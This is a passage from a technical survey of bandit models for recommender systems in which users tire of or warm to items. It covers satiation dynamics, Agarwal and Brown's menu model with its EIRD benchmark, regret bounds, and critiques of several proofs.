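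Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2021), in *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*, compare their model with the recharging bandits of Kleinberg and Immorlica, in which an item's reward grows with the time since it was last shown, but at a decreasing rate. Under that condition, a greedy recommender that knows the reward curves earns at least half as much as the best plan. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) covers recharging bandits and several related models, and lets the recommender show several items per round. *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (2022) gives a better planning method and achieves sublinear regret.

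Laforgue and colleagues drop the condition that recovery slows down. In their last-switch-dependent model, an item's reward depends on how many times in a row the recommender has just shown it or, during a break, on how long ago it was last shown. Rewards can only fall during a run, but they may rise and fall during a break, so the model can represent a song that suits Friday evenings.

Greedy choice can now fail badly. Suppose a song earns 1 after a break and 0.01 when repeated, while the only alternative earns 0. A greedy recommender keeps repeating the song because 0.01 is more than 0. Over a thousand rounds it earns about 11, whereas alternating between the two earns 500.

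Finding the best sequence is NP-hard in this model, even when all rewards are known, so Laforgue and colleagues look for a good block of d items and repeat it. If rewards stay constant during a run, what came before a block affects only the first showing of each item in it, so repeating the best block loses at most K/d per round compared with the best sequence. Their algorithm excludes those first showings when it estimates rewards. Longer blocks come closer to the best sequence but take longer to learn, and balancing the two gives regret of order KT^(3/4).

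This rate counts only rounds and leaves out the computing time the algorithm needs to solve a hard planning problem. For rewards that only rise during a break, *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023) gives an efficient method for finding a plan that earns a constant fraction of the best possible reward. The paper leaves open how to turn this method into a learning algorithm with the best possible regret.

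### Satiation that builds up and fades

Time since the last showing misses part of boredom, because a song heard once yesterday and a song heard ten times yesterday are equally rested. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a satiation level s, a rescaled version of the fatigue level described earlier. It changes by

s ← γ(s + 1) if the recommender shows the item, and s ← γs if not

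where γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that remains from one round to the next. The item's reward is its base reward minus c·s, where c measures how much satiation matters. With a base reward of 1 and γ = c = 0.5, repeated showings earn 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, approaching 0.5. During a break, satiation halves each round.

The greedy rule always shows the item with the highest immediate reward. If all items have the same parameters and satiation has no random component, this rule shows them in rotation, which is optimal. When items differ, it can be better to rest the current favorite even while its immediate reward is still the highest, because the rest will make its later reward higher.

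Exact planning quickly becomes slow. With five items and 30 rounds, Leqi and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to compute the best sequence. Planning in blocks of up to 15 rounds took less than 2 seconds and earned a similar reward. In theory, over T rounds, planning in blocks of √T rounds loses only about √T in total reward compared with the best sequence, because satiation from before a block soon fades.

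When the recommender doesn't know γ and c, it first spends about T^(2/3) rounds showing each item many times in a row, and estimates both parameters from the resulting decline in reward. It then plans in blocks of w rounds. Regret is of order K^(1/2)T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, but the benchmark starts each block from the state the recommender produced. With w = 1, this is the dynamic regret that ranked the series and the treat in the wrong order. Longer blocks include more of each recommendation's later effects. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) also bounds regret against the best item in each round.

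The learning method assumes that the first showing of an item reveals its base reward exactly, and that all randomness comes from changes in satiation. A single click or missed click can't reveal the base reward exactly, so a real recommender would need many observations of each item, and waiting for satiation to fade between them would slow learning.

### Limited memory and similar items

*Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) assumes that an item's average loss depends only on how often the recommender has shown it in the last m rounds. This dependence can take any form, so users may like an item more over the first few showings and then tire of it. With K items and T rounds, the paper's algorithm has regret of order mK√T against the best sequence of recommendations, and no algorithm can beat order √(mKT), up to logarithms. For ten items, a memory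 of ten rounds and a million rounds, the upper rate is 100,000 and the lower is 10,000. The T^(2/3) lower bound for users with memory doesn't apply because it relies on losses that drift, and here the average loss is a fixed function of the number of recent showings.

*Weighted Tallying Bandits* (2023) lets some of the last m rounds count more than others, as when memories fade. It also assumes that showing some single item repeatedly eventually does at least about as well as any other sequence. The recommender can then show each remaining item in runs of at least m rounds and drop the ones that do worse. Under this assumption, the memory length m adds a separate term to regret instead of multiplying it. The assumption fits a skill that improves with practice, but not a listener who needs variety.

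All of these models treat similar items, such as two thrillers, as unrelated. *Linear Bandits with Memory* (2023) describes items by features, so that showing one item also changes the appeal of similar items. An exponent γ (unrelated to the γ above) sets the direction of the change. If the recommender has shown an item n times in the last m rounds, and only unrelated items otherwise, the item's reward is multiplied by (1 + n)^γ. With γ = −1/2, three recent showings halve the reward. With a positive γ, repeated showings raise it. In both cases, a greedy recommender can have linear regret even if it knows the user's tastes.

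The algorithm for this model also learns a block of items to repeat, and until recently its best regret bound was of order T^(3/4). *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (Ann, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same algorithm achieves order √T. The recommender fixes a whole block before seeing the responses, but the older proof analyzed the items as if the recommender had chosen them one by one, so its bound on the regret from learning grew in proportion to the block's length. Ann and colleagues treat the block as one decision, which removes that growth and makes much longer blocks worthwhile. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound falls from about 32,000 to 1,000. They also give an algorithm with a √T rate for clicks and bounded ratings, where rewards are not a linear function of the user's tastes.

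### Fatigue and reinforcement in film ratings

Sato and Ito tested their model of interacting items on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They took the 73 people with at least 4,096 ratings, treated 20 genres as the items, and predicted each person's last rating from the earlier ones. Fixed averages for each genre gave a mean squared error of 0.616. A model in which past films change later ratings gave 0.572, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the average fitted model, horror films lowered the ratings of later horror films, while comedies raised them.

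When Sato and Ito also allowed self-reinforcement, the error fell slightly further, to 0.566. Repetition lowered ratings for more than half of the fitted genre combinations but raised them for many others.

This is weak evidence for either effect because the model fits 420 parameters to each person, and MovieLens records when people rated films, which may be long after they watched them. If the mixture is real, a recommender that assumes fatigue will pause recommendations of some items just as the user is starting to enjoy them.

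## Menus, memory and the consumption patterns a recommender can bring about

Most services show several items at once and let the user pick one. The recommender controls only the menu, and the user's past choices affect what they pick from it. In Agarwal and Brown's menu model, sublinear regret is impossible against two natural benchmarks, even for a recommender that knows exactly how the user's preferences change. It is possible against a weaker benchmark, consisting of the patterns of choice that the recommender can produce regardless of what the user chose before.

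### A round of the menu model

There are n items, and each of the T rounds has five steps.

1. The preference model M turns the user's memory vector v into a score between 0 and 1 for every item. Call these scores s_1 to s_n.
2. The recommender shows a menu of k items.
3. The user picks one of them. The probability of picking item i is s_i divided by the total score of the items on the menu.
4. The recommender sees which item the user picked and receives that item's reward. It doesn't learn what the other items would have paid.
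5. The choice enters the user's memory. If v summarizes t earlier choices and the user picks item i, the new memory vector is (t·v + e_i) / (t + 1), where e_i has a 1 for item i and a 0 for every other item.

As a user's history grows, each new choice changes an item's share of it less. If an item accounts for 30 of 100 past choices, choosing it again raises its share from 0.3 to about 0.307. If it accounts for 3,000 of 10,000, choosing it again raises its share only to about 0.30007.

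Scores and rewards are separate. The reward could be the ad revenue from a video, and an adversary may set it differently in every round. The reward doesn't depend on the user's history, which affects only how likely the user is to pick the video. The recommender can work out v because it sees every choice, but it doesn't know the preference model M, which can take many forms. For instance, choosing one thriller might raise the scores of all thrillers and lower those of documentaries.

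If the scores never change, this is a standard model of shopping called multinomial logit (MNL). *MNL-Bandit* (2017) studies a seller who must learn which menu of products earns the most from such shoppers, who may also buy nothing. According to *Optimal Online and Offline Algorithms for Contextual MNL* (2026), the best possible regret for this problem is of order √(nT), up to logarithms. For n = 100 items and T = 1,000,000 rounds, √(nT) is 10,000, so menus by themselves don't prevent learning.

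The user picks one item from a menu of k, so the recommender can't pull an arm directly unless k = 1, in which case the user has no choice to make and the model is an ordinary adversarial bandit. With k = 2, the recommender can show an item in every round, but if all scores are equal, the user picks it only half of the time. The best single item is therefore an unfair benchmark, because it assumes that the user picks that item in every round. A fairer benchmark must account for which choices the recommender can bring about.

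### What the recommender can bring about now

At memory v, each menu determines a probability distribution over the item the user chooses next. If the recommender picks its menu at random, the user's choice follows a weighted average of these distributions. The set of all such averages is called the instantaneously realizable distributions, or IRD(v).

Take three items with scores 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and menus of two.

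| Menu | Chance of item 1 | Chance of item 2 | Chance of item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Items 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Items 2 and 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No average of these rows gives item 1 more than 2/3, so the recommender can't get the user to choose it 70% of the time. It can get the user to choose all three items equally often by showing items 2 and 3 together in half of the rounds and each of the other menus in a quarter of them.

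Listing every menu soon becomes impractical, since 100 items make about 17 trillion menus of ten. In their later paper, Agarwal and Brown give a test that avoids the list. For a target distribution x, they define the menu time of item i as

μ_i = k · (x_i / s_i) / Σ_j (x_j / s_j)

The target belongs to IRD(v) exactly when no item's menu time exceeds 1, because menu times always add up to k, the number of places on the menu, and an item can't fill more than one place. A low-scoring item has to appear more often for each time the user picks it, so its menu time is higher for the same x_i.

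| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Menu time if each item gets 1/3 of choices | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Menu time if the shares are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 | 1.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Dividing the remaining 30% differently between items 2 and 3 doesn't help, because they have the same score and item 1's menu time stays at 1.08.

The proof in one direction is short. Suppose the recommender shows menu K with probability p_K, and let S_K be the total score of its items. The user picks item i with probability x_i, which is the sum of p_K s_i / S_K over the menus that contain i. So x_i / s_i is the sum of p_K / S_K over those menus, which is at most W, the same sum over all menus. Adding x_i / s_i over all items counts each menu k times and gives kW. The menu time μ_i is therefore (x_i / s_i) / W, which is at most 1.

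Conversely, suppose no menu time exceeds 1. The recommender can then start from a distribution over menus in which each item i appears with probability μ_i. If it reweights each menu's probability in proportion to the menu's total score S_K, the weight cancels the S_K in the user's choice probabilities. The user then picks item i with probability proportional to s_i μ_i, and therefore to x_i. Agarwal and Brown construct these menus greedily, always including the items with the most menu time left, and the computing time is polynomial in the number of items.

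### A mix that doesn't last

One natural benchmark takes the best distribution that the recommender could bring about when the user's past choices are spread evenly over all items (uniform memory), and repeats it in every round. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can keep regret against this benchmark sublinear, even if it knows M.

Their example uses menus of two. For a large number of items, and leaving out a small constant that keeps every score above zero, the scores are

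s_1 = (1 + v_1) / 2, s_2 = (1 − v_1) / 2, and 1/2 for every other item

Each time the user picks item 1, they like it more and item 2 less. Item 1 gives a reward of α in the first half of the run, and item 2 gives a reward of β in the second half. All other rewards are zero.

At uniform memory, v_1 is close to 0, so all scores are about 1/2 and a menu of items 1 and 2 produces an even split. An even split in every round would earn (α + β)T/4.

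But an even split changes the user's preferences. Once item 1 makes up half of their past choices, the two items' scores are 0.75 and 0.25, and the user picks item 2 from the same menu only a quarter of the time. Pairing item 2 with some third item raises its share to a third, the most any menu can achieve. By the menu-time test, an even split would now require item 2 to fill 1.5 places on every menu, when it can fill at most one.

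Let p be the share of item 1 in the user's choices during the first half. The recommender earns αpT/2 in that half. In the second half v_1 never falls below p/2, so the user picks item 2 with probability at most (2 − p) / (4 − p). Let β = 22α.

- If p is at most 1/3, the recommender earns at most αT/6 in the first half, against αT/4 for the benchmark. In the second half it can't do better than the benchmark, because the user never picks item 2 more than half of the time. Regret is at least αT/12.
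- If p is above 1/3, the user picks item 2 with probability at most 5/11 in the second half, which leaves the recommender at least βT/44 = αT/2 behind. It can have gained at most αT/4 on the benchmark in the first half, so regret is at least αT/4.

The paper's figure of αT/6 for the first case doesn't account for this phase lasting only T/2 rounds. Correcting it doesn't change the conclusion. If β is 1, the smaller gap is T/264, or about 3,800 over a million rounds.

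A recommender given all the rewards in advance can still fall this far short. No sequence of menus reaches the benchmark's total reward, because the benchmark is calculated as if the even split were still available after the user's preferences have changed. External regret has a similar flaw, since it adds up the gains from one-round departures that could not all occur in the same history.

Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, prove a general version of this result for systems that react to a decision-maker. If every available action moves the system by at least some fixed distance whenever it is near a certain state, no algorithm can compete with staying in that state. The system can't be very close to the state in two consecutive rounds, so if the loss is the distance from the state, the total loss grows linearly with the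 number of rounds. In the example above, the theorem applies if the user's memory fades at a steady rate, because no menu can then hold the memory at an even split.

### A commitment that has to come early

A benchmark based on menus avoids this flaw. It is the total reward from showing the user the same menu in every round, or drawing every menu from the same distribution, given the choices the user would then have made. Regret against this benchmark is a form of policy regret, because the benchmark's menus are evaluated on the history they would have produced. Agarwal and Brown show that this regret can still be linear.

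Their second example also uses menus of two. Three of the items are a, b and c, and the scores are

- λ + (1 − ε)v_b for item b
- λ + (1 − ε)v_c for item c
- λ + (1 − ε)(1 − v_b) for a and all the rest

where λ is above 0 and ε is above λ. Items b and c each reinforce themselves, and every choice of b makes a less attractive.

For the first two thirds of the run, items a and b each give a reward of α and the other items give zero. In the last third, c gives a reward of β, b gives zero, and every other item gives −β. The recommender has no information about β beforehand, and β may be zero.

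If the recommender always shows a and b, the user picks each of them half of the time on average, because the two scores are symmetric. The same holds for b and c. The totals for these two menus are

Always a and b: 2αT/3 − βT/6

Always b and c: αT/3 + βT/6

If β is zero, the best menu consists of a and b. To keep regret sublinear, the recommender must show this menu in nearly every round of the first phase, because if the menu included any other item, the user would sometimes choose it. By the end of that phase, c makes up almost none of the user's memory, so its score is low.

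If β is then large, the recommender should have been showing b and c from the start. Suppose the chance of c stays at least δ below one half for the rest of the run. The recommender then loses at least δβT/3 in the last third compared with always showing b and c. Its lead from the first phase is about αT/3, so regret is linear whenever δβ > α.

Suppose, for example, that λ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.2, and the run lasts 900,000 rounds. If the recommender switches to offering b and c after 600,000 rounds, the user picks c with probability 1/6 at first, and about 19% of the time over the remaining 300,000 rounds.

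| Plan | Total if β = 0 | Total if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b, then b and c | 120,000 | 176,000 |
| b and c throughout | 60,000 | 210,000 |

The first plan falls 34,000 short of the best fixed menu in one future, and the second falls 60,000 short in the other. Both gaps grow in proportion to T. Showing b and c for only part of the first phase doesn't avoid this, because if β is zero, showing them for any fixed fraction of the rounds loses an amount proportional to T.

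A recommender that knows the future rewards could achieve this benchmark, unlike the even split, because it would know β and could pick the right menu at the start. Regret is linear because the recommender has to commit before it learns β and can't undo the commitment in time. After t choices without c, the user would have to pick c in each of the next t rounds before c made up half of their memory. A user who forgets old choices would be easier to steer back to c, and some of the algorithms in the next section exploit this.

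Fixed menus are also awkward benchmarks because the user's choices can take a very long time to settle. In this example, b's expected share under the menu of a and b approaches one half, but the gap shrinks only like t^(−0.2), so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds. This is one reason Agarwal and Brown give for defining benchmarks by what the user chooses rather than what the recommender shows.

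### Choices available at every memory

Their solution is to admit only those distributions that the recommender can produce whatever the user remembers. This is the EIRD set, short for everywhere instantaneously realizable distributions:

EIRD = the intersection of IRD(v) over all memory vectors v

A distribution x is in the EIRD set if, for every memory, there are menus that can produce it. These menus may differ from one memory to another. If all scores are fixed and equal, for example, every IRD set is the same, and the EIRD set contains all distributions in which no item has a share above 1/k.

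In any given round, a recommender that always produces x has the same expected reward whatever the history, because history affects only the menus it needs to produce x. External regret and policy regret against x are therefore equal. The first example doesn't apply here, because its even split becomes unavailable once the user has changed and so is not in the EIRD set. The second doesn't apply either, because an early mistake can't make any distribution in the EIRD set unreachable.

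The set is also convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. If distributions x and y are in the set, then at any memory vector one random mix of menus produces x and another produces y. The recommender can produce wx + (1 − w)y by using the first mix with probability w and the second with probability 1 − w. It can do this at every memory vector, so the mixture is in the EIRD set.

The EIRD set can be empty, however. If an item's score falls to zero at some memory, the user won't pick it at that memory, so no distribution in the set can give it a positive share. Agarwal and Brown therefore assume that every score is at least λ at every memory, and they show that the set contains the uniform distribution if λ is at least k²/n. Their later paper lowers this threshold to k/n, and Brown and colleagues use (k − 1)/(n − 1). For 100 items and menus of five, the thresholds are 0.25,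 0.05 and about 0.04.

The menu-time test explains the lowest threshold. The hardest memory for producing item i is one at which i scores λ and every other item scores 1. The menu time of i is then at most 1 exactly when

x_i ≤ λ / (λ + k − 1)

If no item's share exceeds this cap, the distribution is in the EIRD set, whatever the preference model does above λ. The uniform distribution, which gives every item 1/n, satisfies the cap when λ is at least (k − 1)/(n − 1). If every item has a memory at which it is this unpopular, then every distribution in the EIRD set must satisfy the cap, and the set is empty when λ is below (k − 1)/(n − 1). With k = 1 the cap is 100%, as in an ordinary bandit.

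### How varied the choices have to be

A platform may want its users to choose a variety of items. Agarwal and Brown measure variety by entropy, −Σ x_i log x_i, where x_i is the fraction of the time the user picks item i. Entropy is 0 if the user always picks the same item and log n if they pick all n items equally often. Agarwal and Brown require the user's choices over the whole run to have at least a given entropy, and prove that every distribution of sufficiently high entropy is close to some distribution in the EIRD set.

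The theorem applies to a given distribution with entropy at least log n − γ. If the tolerance τ is at least e^(−γ) and λ is at least k²e^(γ/τ)/n, then the EIRD set contains a distribution that differs from the given one in at most a share of order τ of the choices.

The proof splits the items into groups of at least n/e^(γ/τ) items with nearly equal shares, apart from a remainder whose total share is of order τ. With λ this large, the EIRD set contains the uniform distribution over any group of that size. Because the set is convex, it also contains mixtures of these uniform distributions, and one of these mixtures is close to the original distribution.

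The conditions are very hard to meet in practice. With τ = 0.1, γ must be at least 2.3, and menus of five then require a catalog of at least 250 billion items, even if λ is 1.

The cap from the menu-time test gives a much better guarantee for realistic catalogs. For 10,000 items, menus of five and λ = 0.1, the cap is 2.4% of the choices per item. If a distribution's entropy is within 0.11 of the maximum, which is about 9.2, no item can exceed the cap, so the distribution must be in the EIRD set. If the entropy is within 0.3 of the maximum, a single item can have up to 5.6% of the choices, but moving about 3% of the choices to other items is always enough to satisfy the cap.

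The regret guarantee depends on the cap on any single item's share of the user's choices. High entropy is sufficient to meet this cap but far from necessary. A user who spreads their choices evenly over 41 items also meets it, with an entropy of only 3.7.

Agarwal and Brown present their results as an argument for diversity. They argue that recommendations that don't concentrate on a few items keep users out of "rabbit holes" from which it is hard to draw them back, and that this makes low regret possible. The argument holds for concentration on a few items, but the EIRD set doesn't distinguish between similar and dissimilar items. A user who watches 41 conspiracy videos in equal proportion satisfies the cap as well as one who watches 41 unrelated films. Their entropy requirement would exclude the first user if it were strict enough, but it doesn't take topics into account either. A platform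 that wants variety across topics has to impose it separately.

### What the benchmark leaves out

A recommender with no regret against the EIRD set may still collect far less reward than it could. Suppose there are three items, menus of two, and a user with self-reinforcing preferences s_i = (1 + v_i)/2. Item 1 always gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0.

If the user's past choices are divided equally between items 2 and 3, the scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, and the recommender can get item 1 chosen at most 40% of the time. No distribution in the EIRD set can therefore give it more than 40%. But the recommender could put item 1 on every menu, alongside whichever of the other two has the smaller share in memory. Item 1's share a would then settle where

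a = 2(1 + a) / (5 + a)

which gives a ≈ 0.56. An algorithm that earns 0.40 per round has no regret by this benchmark, although 0.56 was available.

The same problem arises when repetition bores the user. If s_i = 1 − v_i/2, an item that the user has always chosen scores 0.5 and the others score 1. The user will then choose that item at most a third of the time, whatever the recommender does, so the EIRD set contains only the uniform distribution. Yet if the recommender always shows items 1 and 2, the user tires of both equally and picks item 1 half of the time.

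With more items, the gap can be much larger. For 100 items, menus of five and λ = 0.05, the cap is 1.2%, but the recommender could get one item chosen 83% of the time at a memory where that item scores 1 and all the others score 0.05. Agarwal and Brown acknowledge that under this benchmark the user may pick the best item in only about T/n rounds.

Diversity therefore makes learning tractable partly by weakening the benchmark used to measure regret. Sublinear regret is still a meaningful result, because the guarantee holds and the patterns in the EIRD set remain available even when rewards change adversarially. The guarantee doesn't imply that varied recommendations yield higher rewards than concentrated ones. Whether they do depends on how users react to repetition.

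*Assortment Optimization Under History-Dependent Effects* (He, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) studies a case in which variety does pay. It uses sales data from a company cafeteria in China to estimate how a dish's appeal depends on whether the cafeteria offered it on recent days. Diners tired of repeated dishes, but the effect lasted only two or three days. In an out-of-sample test, menus that accounted for this effect earned about 10.4% more than menus that assumed fixed preferences, and they were more varied. The managers' own menus were also varied but earned the least. Variety seems to have helped because the new menus brought dishes back once diners were no longer tired of them.

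Unlike the menu model, the cafeteria model tracks what was offered rather than what people ate, and it lets diners decline every dish. It also plans one menu for everyone in advance, using estimates assumed to be correct. The study is therefore evidence about the value of planning for boredom, but not about how quickly a recommender could learn to do it.

A less restrictive benchmark would include every self-sustaining distribution, meaning one that the recommender can produce when the user's memory already matches it. The 56% share for item 1 is an example. Agarwal and Brown prove that, even with fixed rewards and a known preference model, no fast algorithm can estimate the best reward from such a distribution in every case unless all NP problems have efficient randomized algorithms. Most computer scientists doubt that they do.

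The proof encodes a hard network problem, maximum independent set, in a preference model. The problem is to find the largest group of points in a network with no two connected. The user's memory vector represents a proposed group. If no two of its points are connected, the score of the only item that gives a reward is proportional to the group's size, so maximizing reward from this user means finding the largest such group.

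The result means that a benchmark larger than the EIRD set needs assumptions about how scores depend on memory. Such a benchmark may still suit some applications, since real users are unlikely to have preferences like these. If an item's score stays roughly in line with its share in memory, and the user gradually forgets, Agarwal and Brown can use a benchmark that includes almost every distribution of choices.

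## Algorithms for users with lasting and fading memories

A recommender can keep regret against the EIRD set sublinear even if it doesn't know the preference model beforehand. This is hard because it has to learn how the user's scores depend on past choices, and every menu it shows in order to learn adds another choice to the user's history. Agarwal and Brown first solved this problem for users who give all past choices equal weight. Their later algorithms cover users who gradually forget, and for some of these users the recommender can compete with almost every distribution of choices.

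### Preferences that a recommender can learn locally

A recommender can't simply visit many different memory vectors and measure the scores at each one. Suppose it wants to visit ten, each with a different item making up 60% of the user's past choices and every other item at most 10%. If item 1 accounts for 60 of the first 100 choices, its share takes at least 500 more choices to fall to 10%. Each move to a new vector therefore makes the history at least six times as long, so after nine moves it is at least 10 million times its original length.

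Agarwal and Brown prove more generally that if an algorithm needs the scores at m memory vectors that are all at least some fixed distance apart, the number of rounds grows exponentially with m. This holds even if the recommender can dictate every choice and read the user's exact scores without using extra rounds.

They therefore assume that the preference model belongs to a locally learnable class, meaning that a limited number of approximate measurements close to one memory vector is enough to predict the scores at every other memory vector. Polynomials are the main example. Two points determine a line, and d + 1 points determine a curve of degree d, however close together they are.

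| How an item's score depends on memory | Measurements needed | What it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree d in the item's own share | order d | A user who warms to an item and later tires of it |
| Polynomial of degree d in the shares of all n items | order n^d | Groups of items that reinforce each other and displace other groups |
| Sum of ℓ waves in the item's own share | order nℓ, up to logarithms | A user who goes through phases |

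The last two rows have extra conditions. Polynomials in several shares must either contain no squares or higher powers of any one share, or produce scores that always add up to the same total. The waves must have clearly different frequencies, and the region must be large enough to tell them apart. Piecewise functions, including neural networks built from linear pieces, do not qualify, because measurements on one piece give no information about the others.

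Predicting scores far from the small region where they were measured also magnifies errors. With 100 items and menus of five, the algorithm takes all its measurements while each item's share is between about 0.98% and 1.02%. If an item's score changes linearly with its share, extending the line to a share of 100% can multiply a measurement error by about 5,000. Predicting the score there to within 0.01 would take tens of billions of observations, and far more if the relationship is curved.

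### Steering, measuring and fitting

The 2022 algorithm has five steps.

1. Show the k items that the user has chosen least often, round after round, until the past choices are almost evenly spread.
2. Use the same method to steer the user's memory to a nearby point where the algorithm needs a measurement.
3. Show a series of menus that all contain item 1 and together cover every item. With 100 items and menus of five, this takes 25 menus. If the user picks item 7 twice as often as item 1 from the same menu, its score is twice as high.
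4. Steer back to an even spread and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining point. Then fit the preference model to the measurements.
5. For the rest of the run, choose a target distribution in each round, use the fitted model to find menus that produce it, and adjust the target according to the rewards.

The recommender has to steer the user before it has any information about their preferences. In step 1, an item whose share of the user's picks is too low stays on the menu until it catches up, and the minimum score λ ensures that the user picks it often enough. When λ is at least k²/n, the EIRD set contains every distribution close enough to uniform, so the recommender can reach all its measurement points whatever the user's preferences are.

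### Optimizing over a shrinking set

In step 5, the recommender restricts its targets to distributions that have been realizable at every memory vector since the step began. It removes more distributions from this set as the user's memory changes. Apart from small errors in the fitted model, the set always contains the whole EIRD set, which the recommender can't compute because it is an intersection over infinitely many memory vectors. The best distribution in the EIRD set therefore remains available throughout.

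Many bandit algorithms require the permitted set in advance, but gradient descent can work with one that shrinks. It moves the target a small step in the direction that seems to increase the reward. If the new target lies outside the permitted set, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest point inside.

Let x* be the best distribution in the final, smallest set. Whenever the current target earns much less than x*, the gradient step tends to move it closer to x*. This can't happen very often, because the target starts at a limited distance from x*. Replacing a target outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside never moves it further from x*, because the permitted sets are convex and all contain x*.

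The recommender sees only the reward of the item the user picks, so it has to estimate the gradient. It shifts the target by a distance δ in a random direction and multiplies the reward by n/δ. If rewards tend to be higher after shifts in one direction, the estimates point that way on average.

The same method can enforce a minimum level of variety. Distributions with at least a given entropy form a convex set, so the recommender can keep its targets inside that set as well.

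### Where the T^(3/4) rate comes from

Measuring a score to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations, and each observation adds a choice to the user's memory. If the user has made t choices, 1/ε² more can shift their memory by about 1/(ε²t). To keep this shift below ε, the user must already have made about 1/ε³ choices, one per round. The recommender may receive no reward during those rounds. Afterwards, errors of size ε in the scores reduce the reward by about ε per round.

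The total loss is therefore about 1/ε³ + εT. With ε = T^(−1/4), both terms equal T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, a million rounds give an accuracy of about 0.03, with a thousand observations per measurement and a learning phase of about 32,000 rounds.

The optimization in step 5 has the same rate for a different reason. Random shifts of size δ lower the total reward by about δT, but smaller shifts make the gradient estimates noisier, which lowers it by about another n√T/δ. Setting δ = T^(−1/4) makes both losses of order T^(3/4), ignoring the dependence on n. Improving only the learning or the optimization would not improve the overall rate.

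### Estimating the scores again and again

In their later paper, Agarwal and Brown give older choices less weight. A choice made s rounds before the latest one has weight γ^s, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The effective memory is 1/(1 − γ) rounds. With γ = 0.999 it is 1,000 rounds, and the last 1,000 choices carry about 63% of the weight. They let this memory grow as T^c, where T is the total number of rounds. If T is one million and c = 1/2, the memory is 1,000 rounds.

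The new algorithm estimates the scores at the current memory vector instead of modeling the user's preferences at every possible memory. It uses these estimates until the vector has moved too far, then estimates the scores again. This requires that scores not change abruptly, so the paper assumes that they are Lipschitz, meaning that a change in memory can change a score by at most L times as much. A neural network with bounded weights meets this condition even if it is piecewise linear.

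The approach also works with γ = 1, where users forget nothing, so low regret does not require polynomials or waves even in that case. The exponential lower bound still holds, but it applies to algorithms that must measure scores at distant memory vectors, and a recommender needs only the scores at the user's current memory vector.

An estimate with accuracy ε again takes about 1/ε² rounds. Each round moves the memory vector by at most about 1/T^c, so the estimate stays valid for about εT^c rounds. The recommender therefore spends a fraction 1/(ε³T^c) of its time estimating. This fraction equals ε when ε = T^(−c/4), which gives regret of order T^(1−c/4) against the EIRD set. For a million rounds, T^(1−c/4) is about 32,000 at c = 1 and 178,000 at c = 1/2. Longer memories make the problem easier here because estimates stay valid longer.

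Agarwal and Brown also replace the optimizer with one that spreads each observed reward over many later updates, which reduces the noise in the gradient. They give it a bound of order √T when the scores are accurate, but the proof seems to leave out the loss from acting on old rewards. Including that loss doesn't change the T^(1−c/4) rate.

This rate omits very large factors. The full bound includes (n/λ)^(3/2), which is about 89,000 for 100 items and a minimum score of 0.05. Even with c = 1 and L = 1, the bound falls below T only after about 6 × 10^19 rounds. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem guarantees nothing useful over a single user's lifetime.

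### When scores follow memory

The EIRD set can limit every item to about 1% of the choices. To compete with more concentrated distributions, Agarwal and Brown assume that scores are scale-bounded, which ties each item's score to its share of memory v_i:

((1 − λ)v_i + λ) / σ ≤ s_i ≤ σ((1 − λ)v_i + λ)

With σ = 1, the score is the item's share plus a small allowance for items the user has rarely chosen. With σ = 1.5 and a small λ, an item that makes up 40% of memory scores between about 0.27 and 0.6. The theorem requires σ to be at most √(n/(2k)), or about 3.2 for 100 items and menus of five. The assumption therefore suits users who come to prefer what they often choose, and rules out users who get so bored with a favorite that they prefer almost anything else.

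The recommender can then compete with the smoothed simplex, which contains every distribution of the form

(1 − φ)x + φ × uniform, with φ = 4kλσ²

where x can be any distribution at all. For 100 items, menus of five, λ = 0.001 and σ = 1.5, φ is 4.5%, so a single item can have about 95.5% of the choices. With such a small λ, the EIRD set may be empty.

The menu-time test shows why such concentrated patterns can last. An item's menu time depends on its target share divided by its score. If the user's memory matches the target, a popular item has both a large share and a high score, so it doesn't need a disproportionate amount of menu time. The recommender can't raise one item's share to 100%, because the other items on the menu still have positive scores and the user sometimes picks them.

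Most of these distributions are available only at some memories, but the recommender can produce any distribution in the smoothed simplex within λφ of the current memory vector. It can therefore move the user's memory across the simplex in small steps. The algorithm has three stages.

1. It shows the same k items for about T^c rounds, which erases most of the earlier history. It then shows the items with the smallest shares until all shares are nearly equal.
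2. It holds memory near this even spread while it estimates the scores.
3. It runs gradient descent on the memory vector itself. Each step lasts somewhat more than T^c rounds, long enough for the user's memory to reach the new target, and the recommender updates its estimates along the way.

The proof has a gap because it estimates an item's score from how often the user picks it, without accounting for the other items on the menu. Suppose there are eight items and menus of two, and four items score twice as high as the rest. If every menu contains either two high-scoring items or two low-scoring ones, the user picks all eight equally often, so their estimated scores are equal. Comparing items only within the same menu, as the algorithm for the EIRD set does, would avoid this and probably preserve the rate.

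### Why some forgetting helps

The stated regret against the smoothed simplex is of order

T^(1−c/2) + T^(1/2+c/2)

leaving out logarithms and a factor of n⁴L. The first term comes from estimating scores. The recommender can hold the user's memory roughly in place for about T^c rounds, which gives it enough observations to reduce the error to T^(−c/2). Over T rounds, errors of this size add up to T^(1−c/2).

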